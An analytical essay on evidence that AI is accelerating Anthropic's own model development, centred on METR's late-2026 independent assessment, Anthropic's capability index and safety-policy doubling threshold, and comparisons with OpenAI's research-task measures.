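Anthropic's staff estimated in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Staff answered these informal polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

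"Productive" can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the fourfold gain in an earlier claim. Under this definition, AI assistance must be as valuable to a company as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

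Someone can honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this standard. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do work in a 40-hour week that would have taken her 160 hours without it. But 100 of those 160 hours are for extra charts, tests and small tools that she wouldn't have made by hand, and that are worth a fifth as much per hour as her usual work. The week's output is then worth 60 + 20 = 80 hours of her usual work, a twofold gain.

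METR had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic used that survey to argue that its model could not automate research, whereas the October polls suggest an enormous speed-up, but the same weaknesses limit both conclusions.

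### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on much broader evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people.

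Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and records of how efficiently its models learned in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also provided staff numbers, code counts, surveys by team, spending on AI agents, and documents on research that AI systems had done autonomously. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met the METR team often and prepared data for it. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

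METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety.

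Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some members disagreed with the conclusion. The result surprised many people outside the company too. Zvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

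Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, after METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

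METR was free to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and did. But much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers who saw all of it might still have disagreed. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

### The change in Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. Three of the newest models, which finished training between July and October 2026, were unreleased at the time. So that they shared a timeline with the others, METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them.

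Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they had in the previous two. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in the system card, the technical document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models.

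The estimated acceleration rose when METR added the latest models. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace, but in that case the estimate should have shrunk as more models arrived.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

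The assumptions matter most when models approach the top of a test. Suppose an earlier model improved from 50% to 78% on one benchmark and a recent one from 90% to 97% on another. Epoch's formula uses an S-shaped curve, which treats these as equal gains in capability if the tests have the same slope. If the difficulty of the tasks followed a normal distribution instead, the second gain would be 22% smaller than the first. If all the earlier gains had been like the first and all the recent ones like the second, switching to the normal distribution would reduce an acceleration of 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so more of its recent gains depend on how the formula treats high scores.

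When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's early results understated how fast its models were improving. If the earlier rate was 36% higher than measured, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 without any change in the recent data. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make the combined figure a poorer guide to Anthropic's research.

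METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. But METR has evidence that the index has sometimes underestimated the growth in real-world effects, so the errors are not all in the same direction.

### How much AI contributed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises the case that AI is responsible as an argument by elimination, in which a burst of hiring, new data or a research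 breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

That argument is weaker if several of these factors kept growing. Companies that raise more money can hire more people and buy more chips for experiments every quarter. METR's finding about compute covers only training, so a growing supply of chips for experiments could explain part of the rise.

METR considers a marked acceleration surprising because ideas get harder to find and much of the usual progress comes from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 8 of the usual 15 points a year on Epoch's index come from training compute and 7 from better software. If Anthropic's progress had the same split and its training compute kept growing at the old rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean 28.5 points a year. Software would have to supply 20.5 of those points, nearly three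 times as many as before.

AI labour could explain this acceleration only if it were very productive. If labour and experiment compute are equally important and ρ = 0 in the production function, tripling the pace of software research on the same chips requires nine times the labour. The staff polls' figure of 12 times is high enough, but Kwa's lower limit of twice the output is much too low. So if the polls are badly exaggerated, other inputs must have contributed more than METR thinks, experiment compute must matter less than in the formula, or the index must overstate the acceleration.

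Staff interviewed by METR said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" in this area.

### The search for bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back further gains over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

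If the finding is right, it weakens the view that a chip shortage will soon cancel out the benefit of faster coding. However, a bottleneck can be hard to see until demand reaches it. If experiments use 70% of the chips set aside for them and demand grows by 10% a month, researchers will notice nothing for about four months and then face a growing queue. Anthropic's own forecasts might predict such a shortage, but they aren't public.

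METR's list also leaves out the time people need to interpret results and choose the next experiment. When AI accelerates research mostly by assisting people, the acceleration still depends on that time.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. If the company passes it, it has committed to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether the speedup was above or below a factor of two, although METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3.

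In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

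METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. In the review, METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

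Later estimates included a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and an index estimate of 1.7, in the Haiku card. These numbers are compatible, given how wide METR's range is, and they don't show the pace rising or falling between August and November. They also don't all measure the same thing, because the threshold covers only AI's contribution, while the index reflects speed-ups from any cause.

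The difference could determine whether Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold. If the total pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be 2.6 if the total pace has tripled and 1.24 if it has risen by 30%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the correct factor is above or below two, even with METR's public evidence.

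In November, Anthropic made the decision on other grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though with uncertainty. In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November, it stated that the company had met the threshold, given the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Both judgements can be correct, because the first is about a released model and the second is partly about future ones. A forecast that a threshold will be passed is weaker evidence than a measurement, but a company that waited for the measurement would act too late for an early warning to be useful.

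In a post on 5 November, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic planned to publish its own report on its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". A useful report would include some of the intermediate measures that METR saw, such as the growth in algorithmic efficiency, since these would show whether the index rose because the research improved.

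### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has described its progress mainly by the tasks its agents can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

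Naam read OpenAI's chart of real research tasks very differently. In his September essay, he treated the length of task that OpenAI's agents could do reliably as essentially flat. He later estimated that they could do tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, which is hardly long enough to call them interns.

Both accounts can be accurate, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the agents complete 80% of 16-minute tasks and, as OpenAI reported in October, 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through these two points, predicts that they complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which agrees with OpenAI's report of nearly half. Naam's horizon describes the short tasks that agents complete reliably, while OpenAI emphasises the long tasks that they complete less often.

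An agent can improve at long tasks while its 80% horizon stays flat if, for example, misunderstood instructions and broken software keep making it fail a fifth of short tasks. How much these failures slow research depends on how quickly people can spot them. A researcher gains a lot from an agent that completes a third of six-hour tasks if checking each result takes ten minutes, but nothing if it takes five hours. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so the work still required much of people's attention.

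OpenAI later published a measure from earlier in the chain. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November the company showed how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the results to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.00 corresponds to a perplexity of 20.1 and a loss of 2.97 to 19.5. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between.

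Unlike a staff poll, perplexity doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. But it doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, and larger training runs lower it even if research gets no faster. To make their figures comparable, companies would also have to test their models on the same text and account for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

### Discoveries as an outside check

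The last step in the chain, from a higher index to greater useful capability, produces evidence outside the companies. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR *Notes*, 14 August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have sped up discovery.

Public records are useful for testing acceleration because no company can redact them and because a new discovery, unlike the answer to a benchmark question, can't have been in a model's training data. They are still hard to interpret. The number of security flaws found can rise because more people are looking, and a mathematician with an AI assistant may publish small results that nobody would have written up before. Discoveries also come out months after the models that helped make them. The models that Anthropic trained between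 July and October contributed to METR's estimate, but a study in August could detect little of their effect.

Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. He adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. These results are much stronger evidence of useful capability than another point on an index. However, progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in AI research, because a proof checker gives mathematicians an unusually clear test of success, and AI researchers have no such test when deciding whether an unexpected result is worth pursuing.

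### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR warns that without observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But a one-off speed-up could also explain a doubled rate over one year. Anthropic's models would make the same total progress over the year whether they improved at a steady 1.9 times the old rate or at a rate that rose evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one. If that rise continued for another year, the average rate in the second year would be 3.7 times the old one, almost double the steady rate.

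Halfway through the first year, the steady pattern would have produced 0.95 years of progress at the old rate and the rising pattern 0.73, a difference of only about three index points at 15 points a year. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would need accurate scores for several models within the year, and estimates that depend little on the choice of formula. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, which favours the rising pattern, but the public can't see how strong that evidence is.

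If AI assistance removed a fixed amount of coding time, most of the benefit would be a one-time gain. In the loop-strength models, acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in capability produces a large enough gain in research. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to show AI's contribution growing with each new AI system. Anthropic's staff polls show this pattern, with the estimated gain doubling in a few months, but they are the weakest of the company's measures.

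Anthropic's decisions may soon make the trend harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay.

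If Anthropic continued to finish a frontier model about every six weeks, the second rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for a third of the time. Older models would still be available, so research might slow only a little. But if the index rises more slowly in 2027, forecasters will have to work out how much of the slowdown came from these delays and how much from diminishing returns.
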